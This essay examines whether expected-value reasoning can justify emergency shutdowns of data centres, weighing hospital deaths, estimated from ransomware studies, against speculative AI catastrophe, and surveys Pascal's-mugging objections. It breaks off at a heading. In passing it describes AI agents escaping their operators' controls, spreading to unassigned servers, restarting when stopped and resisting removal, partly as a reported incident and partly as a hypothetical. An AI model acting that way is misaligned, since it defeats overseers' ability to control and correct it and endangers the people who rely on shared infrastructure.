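# Pascalian objections to expected-value justifications for emergency AI shutdowns

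## The expected-value argument for an emergency shutdown

In debates over the control of artificial intelligence (AI), an emergency shutdown means deliberately disabling data centres, networks or power to stop an AI system, which also disables any other services that share them. Those services may include hospitals, so a shutdown could kill patients. According to the expected-value argument, a shutdown is still justified if the probability that the AI system will cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill, exceeds the number of deaths from the shutdown. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, the product can exceed a few hundred deaths even when the probability is tiny.

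Critics call this reasoning Pascalian, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that the possibility of an infinitely good afterlife makes belief in God the better wager. They object that it lets large enough stakes make up for almost any lack of evidence. Defenders answer that ignoring a small chance of an enormous harm is reckless. Others think the chance of an AI catastrophe is not small, in which case the comparison with Pascal does not apply.

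### The decision

Loss of control is the danger that might call for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Under this definition, nobody controls the AI system any longer, and people could win control back only at enormous cost, if at all. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, use a looser definition, which requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and that the consequences could be catastrophic. The stricter definition fits the argument better, because if engineers can easily end an incident, there is no reason for a shutdown that switches off a hospital's computers.

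Suppose staff at a cloud company find an AI system running on servers that nobody assigned to it, and it starts up again each time they stop it. The same data centres hold the patient records and laboratory systems of several hospitals. The staff cannot tell which machines the AI system has reached. Officials can order all the machines shut off, or they can wait for better evidence while the system perhaps spreads further. Essential services already share dependencies of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals, airlines and financial institutions at once. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats that incident as a glimpse of AI emergencies to come.

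The time for deciding may be short. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A company loses little by pausing its own agents, but officials deciding whether to close a shared data centre might have no more time than that and would also have to consider the risk to patients.

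### The multiplication

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, writes it as

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes of option X, p(o) is the probability of each outcome if one chooses X, and u(o) is its utility, a measure of how good it is. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest total.

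For the shutdown, let value be lives, and let every life count the same. The calculation then needs four quantities:

- D, the number of people the shutdown kills;
- V, the number of lives at stake in the catastrophe;
- p, the probability of the catastrophe if officials leave the system running;
- e, the share of that risk which the shutdown removes.

If the system keeps running, the expected loss is p × V lives. Shutting it down loses D lives for certain, plus an expected p × (1 − e) × V lives from the risk that remains. The rule is therefore to shut down if p × e × V exceeds D.

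The shutdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × e, and this product matters more than p alone. Even if an AI system has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, there is no reason to close a data centre if the system has already copied itself everywhere else, because e is then zero. Gruetzemacher points out that a sophisticated system may have spread to consumer devices that authorities cannot easily reach, and cites a RAND study of global countermeasures that found a complete shutdown of the world's networks particularly difficult.

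The running example uses round numbers. The shutdown kills 500 people (D), the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive (V), and the shutdown removes a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1). The break-even probability, at which expected lives saved equal lives lost, is D/(eV). That is 500 divided by 800 million, or 1 in 1.6 million.

If p is one in a hundred, the shutdown saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the rule favours it whether the hospitals lose 500 patients or 5,000. If p is one in 10 million, the shutdown saves only 80 lives in expectation, and the rule favours leaving the system running. The interesting cases are those where p is just high enough for the rule to favour a shutdown. At one in a million, for example, the shutdown saves 800 lives in expectation, while 500 patients actually die. But it then has only a one in 10 million chance of averting the catastrophe, and otherwise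 the patients die without any lives being saved.

These figures depend on the inputs, some of which are moral choices, such as whether to count lives or years of life. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an online essay that counts only people already alive, estimates the average loss from sudden extinction at 32.5 years of life per person. If the patients who died in the shutdown would otherwise have lived another five years on average, each of their deaths would count about a sixth as much as an average death in the catastrophe, and the break-even probability would drop only to roughly 1 in 10 million.

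Kosonen discusses two arguments for maximising expected utility. The first is that over many repetitions, the average result of a gamble is very likely to be close to its expected value, so maximising expected value is very likely to do best overall. This is a good argument for an insurer but a poor one here, because no world could go through the number of shutdowns required. At p of one in a million, officials would have to order about 10 million shutdowns, and kill 5 billion patients, to expect to avert one catastrophe that kills 8 billion people. Kosonen also notes that the argument depends on assumptions about which gambles will come up.

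The second argument needs no repetition. The mathematical result behind it, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, starts from four conditions on preferences:

- a person can compare any two options;
- someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z;
- a preference for X over Y survives when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third option;
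- if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other such gamble is worse.

Anyone who meets all four behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Kosonen explains that someone who breaks them may be vulnerable to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. This is a serious argument for taking expectations, but it does not show that utility must rise in proportion to the number of lives. The shutdown rule adds that assumption when it treats 8 billion deaths as exactly 16 million times as bad as 500.

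### Where the future lives come from

So far V has counted only people alive today, but much of the literature on human extinction also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises it to 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

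Put V = 10^16 into the running example and the break-even probability falls to 5 in 10 trillion, or 1 in 2 trillion.

Other estimates allow for some doubt that humanity will have a long future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, assumes only a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the billion years. At ten billion lives a century, that still gives an expected 10^14 lives. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10^16 a typical low-end estimate. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that any reasonable figure is at least 10^24, but also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, at ten billion lives a century, with no digital minds.

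| Lives counted | V | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 10^14 | 1 in 20 billion |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10^16 | 1 in 2 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | 10^18 | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10^24 | 1 in 200 quintillion |

Only the number of future people changes between the first row and the last, while the AI system, the hospitals and the evidence stay the same. That change alone moves the argument from a probability of about one in a million to probabilities that nobody has practice in judging.

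The larger values of V also depend on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the biggest scenario given any credence tends to dominate the expected number of future lives. A 0.01 per cent credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives by itself. Even their low estimate of 10^18 could come entirely from a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity settles the solar system. An official who uses such a V therefore multiplies a small chance of catastrophe by a small chance of a vast future. Greaves and MacAskill offer the restricted estimate because they recognise the worry that speculative scenarios could determine the whole result.

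Neither of these works recommends killing patients on a remote chance. Bostrom treats the priority of preventing existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) as a rule of thumb, and says there are other moral ends. Greaves and MacAskill are mostly concerned with how to spend money, and their central claim covers only far-future benefits achievable without net harm in the near future. A shutdown at p of one in a trillion fails that condition badly, because among people alive today it kills 500 and saves, in expectation, less than a thousandth of one life. To justify it, someone would have to use this literature's estimates of future lives but drop the restriction.

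### What emergency planners propose

Published plans for AI emergencies look quite different from the bottom rows of the table. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disable. Class 0 covers local measures that disrupt at most a single facility, such as closer monitoring, isolating a system or an automated kill switch. Class 1 covers shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, or cutting networks. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. A closure of several shared data centres that killed 500 people would probably belong in Class 1.

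Class 2 explicitly allows catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people by disrupting supplies of medicine, food and water. The framework therefore requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and the highest level of political authorisation, and reserves Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose power over its own future.

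Gruetzemacher also proposes damage thresholds for each class of response, which should be roughly proportional to the damage the response would cause. This resembles the expected-value rule, but it weighs harm against harm and treats confidence as a separate requirement. A planner with very little confidence therefore cannot meet the conditions for Class 2 by raising V, as the expected-value rule would allow. The framework does leave a gap, because methods of detection and verification are outside its scope, and Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may be hard to obtain quickly.

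The two approaches need not conflict as long as V counts only people now alive. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown kills one person in a hundred, or 80 million people, and again removes a tenth of the risk. The break-even probability is then 10 per cent, so multiplication alone would justify the shutdown only if the threat were fairly likely. If V is 10^16, the break-even probability for the same 80 million deaths falls to 1 in 12.5 million, and the calculation no longer requires strong evidence of a threat.

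A shutdown power proposed in the UK Parliament in 2026 also includes a standard of likelihood. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let a minister order data centres to close in an emergency that an AI system has caused or worsened. The emergency must pose a catastrophic risk, defined as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale harm. Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September 2026, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

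An incident can meet a planner's definition of catastrophe and still fall far short of justifying a shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But if e is 0.1, a shutdown that kills 500 people saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, only when more than 5,000 are at stake, even if the catastrophe is certain.

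So these emergency plans assume a likely and imminent threat. None of these planners proposes to close data centres on a chance of one in a trillion. The argument from tiny probabilities combines decision theory with estimates of future lives, and it would be unfair to present it as their policy. It is still worth testing, because "reasonable likelihood" is not a number, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An official who needs a threshold may well turn to the expected-value calculation, and if V includes future lives, almost any probability will justify a shutdown.

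It is unclear what evidence could support such a probability. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next hundred years. That probability is also tiny, but astronomers have surveyed the sky. There is no comparable evidence for a figure of 1 in 2 trillion for an AI system that misbehaved this morning. One could as easily choose 1 in 20 billion, which makes the shutdown worth 50,000 expected lives when V is 10^16, or 1 in 200 trillion, which makes it worth five. When p is that small and poorly grounded, is it legitimate to multiply it by the value of the whole human future and weigh the result against 500 patients?

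## Deaths caused by disabling hospital systems

The 500 deaths in the running example are also an estimate, because nobody has measured how many patients an emergency AI shutdown would kill. The closest evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. A hospital under attack can lose access to its patient records, scans and laboratory results, much as it would if the data centre hosting them closed.

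It is not obvious that disabling hospital systems kills many people. The health economist Hannah Neprash told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that a lot of American medical care does little for patients' health, so a hospital that provides somewhat less of it for a week might do no measurable harm. But some outages do seem to have been fatal. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit over a birth at an Alabama hospital during a cyberattack in 2019. The large screen at the nurses' station was not showing the usual fetal heart readings, and nobody noticed that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. The baby died nine months later. The hospital denied responsibility, and the parties settled. A case like this explains how an outage can kill, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

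### The ransomware study

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated how often disabling hospital systems causes deaths. An earlier manuscript with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the study's design. The team compiled a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American health-care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

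The researchers took everyone admitted in the five weeks before an attack and measured the difference in mortality between patients still in hospital when it began and those already discharged. Patients with longer stays tend to be sicker, so some difference would be expected even without an attack. To account for this, the researchers measured the same difference over the same dates at hospitals that were not under attack, and attributed any excess at the attacked hospitals to the attack. This method works only if hospitals cannot see an attack coming and change which patients they admit. In support of that assumption, the researchers found that hospital characteristics such as patient numbers and death rates did not predict when an attack would come.

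Ransomware attacks reduced hospital volume by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week, with recovery within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38 per cent. In the appendix to the published article, Neprash and colleagues give the increase as 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, against average mortality of about 3.7 per cent. That is roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients.

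The manuscript's estimates were lower, and one of them was marginally significant (P = 0.07). The table's last column applies each estimate to 50,000 inpatients, a number explained below.

| Version | Compared with | Increase in in-hospital mortality | Extra deaths among 50,000 inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGlave and colleagues, manuscript | Other hospitals in the same state | 0.77 points (21%) | 385 |
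| McGlave and colleagues, manuscript | Hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points (36%) | 600 |
| Neprash and colleagues, published | Matched hospitals in the same state | 1.27 points (34%) | 635 |
| Neprash and colleagues, published | Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 points (38%) | 700 |

The published study matched the attacked hospitals with similar ones, whereas the manuscript compared them with hospitals across the rest of the state. Both published estimates are significant at the 1 per cent level. Without the two largest attacks, each of which hit many hospitals at once, the estimated increases fall to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and the lower one is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

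The manuscript also reports no similar rise in mortality within 30 days, which includes patients who die soon after leaving hospital. This casts doubt on these figures. Perhaps the attacks partly changed where people died, for example because a hospital without working computers was slow to transfer dying patients to a hospice. Or they may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, in which case the earlier assumption of five years of life lost per patient would be far too high.

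But the 30-day estimates, 0.17 and 0.29 points, are too imprecise to settle this. Their standard errors are about half a point, so they are compatible with no effect or with a rise of a full point. The published abstract and appendix report effects only on deaths in hospital. There is therefore fairly good evidence that more patients die in hospital during an attack, but poor evidence on how much life they lose.

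The systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's published estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing those totals by the mortality increases of 1.27 and 1.40 percentage points implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when an attack began. To kill 500 people, a shutdown would have to affect far more patients or do much more harm to each of them.

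### When neighbouring hospitals fail too

A hospital that loses its computers can send ambulances elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals received 26 per cent fewer emergency patients by ambulance in the first week. Total emergency visits in the surrounding hospital market did not change, so nearby hospitals must have taken nearly all the displaced patients. In the published study, they found no significant rise in mortality among patients already admitted to those nearby hospitals.

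Other evidence suggests that neighbouring hospitals coped less well. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people who had cardiac arrests outside hospital and were treated at hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent during the attack. Cardiac arrests make up a small part of a hospital's work, so even a large drop in these patients' survival could easily go unnoticed in an average over all admissions.

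In either case, the relief depends on having a working hospital nearby. Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones. If hospitals across a city rent computing from the same data centres, a shutdown disables them together, and ambulances have nowhere better nearby to take patients. The ransomware estimates come from attacks that left most neighbouring hospitals working, so they could be much too low for a region-wide shutdown.

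The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of how many hospitals one failure can disrupt. When it happened, Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours as part of a project to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data, about a third. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than two days.

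Tully and colleagues did not measure deaths or any other patient outcome, so we cannot use the outage to estimate D. Their method may also have missed some disruption to cloud-hosted services, which are harder to observe from outside and which a data-centre shutdown would hit first.

In one large outage, researchers looked for deaths and found no increase. The WannaCry ransomware infected 34 hospital trusts in England in May 2017, and five of them diverted ambulances. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6 per cent and that deaths in emergency departments did not change.

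This is less reassuring than it seems, because a researcher stopped the attack from spreading on the evening it began, and the count left out patients who died on the wards. Emergency departments across England had an estimated 11 fewer deaths than usual that week, with a confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more. A few dozen extra deaths on the wards, or a smaller number in emergency departments, could therefore have gone unnoticed. Ghafur and colleagues say nobody knows how the hospital network would have coped with a wider attack.

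However, a later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found an association between WannaCry's impact on a hospital and a higher mortality index in 2017. But the index covers a whole year and the attack lasted only days, so the association may reflect other problems at the hospitals that WannaCry hit.

### Deriving D

The simplest estimate of D multiplies the number of inpatients in the affected hospitals by the increase in their risk of death. If a shutdown disables systems at 100 hospitals with 500 inpatients each, it affects 50,000 patients, and the running example's 500 deaths correspond to an increase of one percentage point. That death toll is within the manuscript's range of 385 to 600 and below the published range of 635 to 700.

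The statistical uncertainty is wider than either range. The 95 per cent confidence intervals around the published estimates run from about 0.4 to 2.3 points, or roughly 200 to 1,140 deaths. Even 1,140 deaths would only raise the break-even probability from 1 in 1.6 million to about 1 in 700,000.

These intervals also depend on the assumption that a shutdown would affect patients as a ransomware attack does. There are several reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that a shutdown would do more harm and others that it would do less.

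The Medicare inpatients in the study were about 74 years old on average, but hospitals also treat children and younger adults, who are less likely to die. If half of the 50,000 patients were younger, and the outage raised their risk by half as much, the published estimates would give 476 to 525 deaths. This happens to be close to 500, but the share of younger patients and their smaller increase in risk are both assumptions.

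The length of the outage matters too. The hospitals in the ransomware study recovered their normal volume within three weeks. Officials who had closed a data centre to stop an AI system might reopen it within hours if the system turned out to be harmless, or keep it closed for months while engineers checked that no copy remained. Recovery from an attack on a single supplier can take months. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests and other samples for hospitals in London. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and services were not fully restored until December.

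Warning hospitals before a shutdown could save lives. Ransomware arrives without notice, but officials who order a shutdown choose its timing. With a few hours' notice, a hospital could print medication lists and allergy records, postpone operations and move its most fragile patients. If officials had to decide within half an hour, most of this would be impossible.

The number of deaths would also depend on which systems fail. Some ransomware attacks hardly disrupt a hospital. In the 31 most severe attacks, where hospitals had to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, McGlave and colleagues found that mortality rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points, which would mean 640 to 935 additional deaths among 50,000 patients. A shutdown that closed only a remote data centre might be milder, since bedside equipment that runs on its own would keep working. Cutting the electricity could be far worse,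 but the ransomware study didn't cover that case.

The multiplication also omits anyone who was not already in hospital when the outage started. For patients admitted during the first week, McGlave and colleagues estimated a smaller increase in mortality, of 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, though they warn that this is harder to interpret because hospitals under attack probably change which patients they accept. If 50,000 more people were admitted that week, this increase would add 215 to 270 deaths. People who die at home because they cannot reach an emergency line or get a prescription would add to the total.

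So 500 deaths is a reasonable estimate for a shutdown that disables about a hundred hospitals' computers for days or weeks while other hospitals nearby keep working. The toll might be zero if the shutdown only closed a data centre with few medical customers, and could be many times higher if it cut power to a whole region.

### Statistical and identified deaths

The expected-value argument treats the deaths from the shutdown as certain. This is nearly right in the sense that an official who disables this many hospitals' systems for days should expect to kill at least one person. Suppose the shutdown increased patients' risk of death by only a hundredth of a percentage point, less than a hundredth of the published estimates. Among 50,000 patients, that would still mean five extra deaths on average, and if the patients' risks were independent, the chance of no extra deaths would be below 1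 per cent.

The number of extra deaths is much less certain, though chance adds little to that uncertainty. If each patient's risk rose by exactly one percentage point, again independently, the number would usually fall within about 45 of 500. Most of the uncertainty is about how much the risk would rise, which depends on things that affect all the patients together, such as how long the outage lasts and whether the next hospital is still working. If officials misjudge one of these, their estimates for every ward will be wrong.

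At the study's average mortality, about 1,850 of the 50,000 patients would die in hospital even without the shutdown. With it, about 2,350 would die, roughly one in five of them because of the shutdown. The additional 500 are statistical deaths, meaning that they appear as a rise in the death rate, but doctors usually cannot tell which patients died because of the shutdown.

The Synnovis attack led to an identified death, meaning one that investigators can connect to a particular person. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reported that King's College Hospital reviewed the care of a patient who had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The hospital did not say that the patient would have lived without the wait. By contrast, the ransomware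 study estimates that attacks killed about 70 people, but no one can tell from it which patients they were.

Before acting, officials could still know a good deal about who would be in danger. Straw and colleagues single out patients for whom minutes matter, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and patients who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly, such as those with diabetes or cancer. They also report that the published ransomware study found larger effects in intensive care. With an hour's warning, a hospital could name the patients in its intensive care beds, though it could not say which of them would die. The expected-value calculation gives every life the same weight, which leaves out the moral question of whether a death counts for more when the victim is known in advance.

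## Pascal's mugging and the argument for shutdown

When V includes future generations, the expected-value rule can favour letting 500 patients die because of a 1 in 2 trillion probability of catastrophe. Many people will feel that something has gone wrong, even if they can't find a mistake in the arithmetic. Philosophers have studied that feeling in a simpler case called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence persuades someone who carefully calculates expected values to hand over money.

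Pascal's original wager involved an infinite reward. A standard reply is that there might equally be a god who admits only atheists to heaven, and if both rewards are infinite, it is hard to see why one should outweigh the other. The mugging uses only finite rewards, so this reply doesn't work against it.

### The price stays the same and the promise grows

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

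Yudkowsky was worried about how an AI system should reason. One standard method gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. But the enormous number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few bits to describe, so adding it to a threat barely lowers the starting probability while raising the stakes by far more than the penalty can offset. An AI that reasoned this way would base every decision on the most extravagant threat it could formulate.

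*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with double the money. When Pascal refuses, the mugger raises the offer to ten times the money (100 livres) and then to 2,000 times (20,000 livres). Pascal still has good reason to refuse. He allows perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of getting back 20,000, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much.

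The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and the expected gain is 100, so he hands it over.

Suppose the price is c, the promised reward is S, and q(S) is the probability of receiving it. Paying has a positive expected value when q(S) × S is greater than c. If q halves each time S grows tenfold, every tenfold increase in the promise multiplies the expected reward by five. The victim is protected from ever-larger promises only if q falls at least as fast as S rises. Larger sums of money are harder to deliver, but larger magical rewards may not be, so once Pascal has granted some chance of magic, a bigger promise barely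 reduces the mugger's credibility.

Pascal could assign lower probabilities to larger promises. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), he says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day, however large the promise. The mugger then introduces a boss, who says that 2^x other muggers are silently making the same promise, so the expected reward grows without limit as x increases. Pascal can choose a formula that falls faster, but his only reason to believe it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

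Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that refusing the mugger might bring similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. This works only if the possibilities balance almost perfectly. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar reply in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) because nothing guarantees an exact balance, and with stakes this large, the slightest imbalance determines which choice has the higher expected value.

### Muggings closer to a shutdown

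Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the local beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. The stranger then cites Bostrom's work, which puts the number of lives still to come on Earth at ten quadrillion, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out early from some other cause, but the £2 pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation.

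The shutdown calculation has the same structure. Suppose officials estimate that an AI system has the same one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, and a shutdown would again remove a tenth of the risk. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the shutdown would save a million lives in expectation, or 10,000 after Pascal's discount for early extinction, and either figure outweighs 500 patients.

Balfour's mugger points out that Pascal will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because every choice slightly changes the chance of extinction. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another might mean crashing into an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in favour of the riskier route, in which that shop's calming blue packaging makes a future leader less rash. The mugger replies that two absurd stories need not be equally probable. Officials who accept this reasoning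 in an AI emergency would struggle to explain why they don't also apply it to road closures and school timetables.

In both of these muggings, the person who does the calculation also bears the loss, but the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a version in which someone else does. A stranger hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, saying that this will spare a vast number of creatures in a distant galaxy from unjust suffering. If the stranger can name a large enough number without making the story much less likely, the expected-value calculation favours torturing the baby. Most people would think it monstrous to agree, not just foolish, as Pascal is in Bostrom's version.

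In Kosonen's "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. There will be 20 million flips over about a billion years, and the chance that any of them lands on heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). But heads would create a thousand googolplex happy planets, so the bargain's expected value is a thousand happy planets, and Pascal accepts. Satan then admits that he misread the odds and that they are far worse, but he raises the prize to match, and Pascal is delighted.

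Kosonen uses this case against the long-run argument for maximising expected value, since the policy almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. The losses would accumulate long before a success became likely, as they would with repeated shutdowns at tiny probabilities.

### How a shutdown compares

| Case | Who pays | Who gains from the claim | Evidence for the claim | Can the stake grow at will? |
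|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's mugger | The person persuaded | The mugger | The mugger's word | Yes |
| Balfour's mugger | The person persuaded | The mugger | Research on the future, but only the mugger's word for the plot | Within the limits of that research |
| Monton's stranger | A baby | Nobody obvious | The stranger's word | Yes |
| Pascal's Hell | Everyone on Earth | Satan | Satan's word | Yes |
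| Emergency shutdown | Hospital patients | Usually nobody | Logs and other traces of the AI system | Not if V counts only people alive today |

In terms of who bears the loss, the shutdown looks worse than an ordinary mugging and is closest to Monton's case, because officials would be sacrificing the lives of patients who have not agreed to the gamble.

The people whose reports would justify a shutdown seem to have less reason to lie than Pascal's mugger does. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) recommends refusing the mugger mainly because paying would attract more muggers, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. By contrast, engineers who report that an AI system keeps restarting on servers nobody assigned to it have little to gain from a shutdown, and their employer may lose a great deal. Somebody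 could fake such an incident, but most reports would not come from people trying to exploit the official's decision rule.

The argument for shutdown can resemble Pascal's mugging even if the AI system demands nothing. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* distinguishes Yudkowsky's threat from Bostrom's offer. A policy of ignoring all blackmail addresses the threat but not the offer, where the difficulty is deciding what to believe. Officials face the same difficulty when an AI system spreads without asking for anything, and no policy about bargaining will resolve it.

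Unlike Pascal, however, they can investigate. Engineers can check where the system is running, what it has copied and whether it resists removal, and their findings may lower or raise the probability of catastrophe. But logs, for example, might make it nearly certain that the system has escaped its operators' control while providing very little evidence about whether it could and would kill everyone. If the official's p is tiny, most of the doubt is probably about that second question.

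*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before such products sway a decision, one should have a lower bound for the probability and an upper bound for the impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose product is as high or higher. With V limited to people alive today, a census provides the upper bound, but the lower bound is much harder to establish. An official who says "at least one in a million" needs some reason why the probability could not be one in a billion, which would cut the expected benefit in the running example from 800 lives to less than one.

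The stake also has no upper bound once future lives are included, and the official can raise it without a mugger by choosing a larger estimate of the future population. The 2017 reply warns of this kind of self-deception, in which people who can win arguments with larger numbers will find themselves writing down larger numbers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, which is good advice for officials too.

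Yudkowsky would not call any of this Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that the problem begins only with numbers like a googolplex, whose size grows much faster than the complexity of describing them. Even the roughly 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes are too few to cause it. Bostrom's mugger offers a stake of 10^18, which Yudkowsky thinks is easy to resist because one can assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger having magic powers.

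Yudkowsky also regrets coining the term, because people now apply it to any proposal with high stakes, whatever its probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* makes the same criticism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison to Pascal's mugging for AI in general, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

This complaint is fair when the probability used to justify a shutdown is 1 in 100, but less convincing when it is 1 in 2 trillion. Yudkowsky's reply to small muggings depends on the freedom to assign a low enough probability. Officials who have no evidence to distinguish 1 in 2 trillion from 1 in 200 trillion can make the calculation come out for or against a shutdown. Pascal faces the same problem in Bostrom's version, which uses a much smaller number than 3↑↑↑↑3.

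### The leverage penalty

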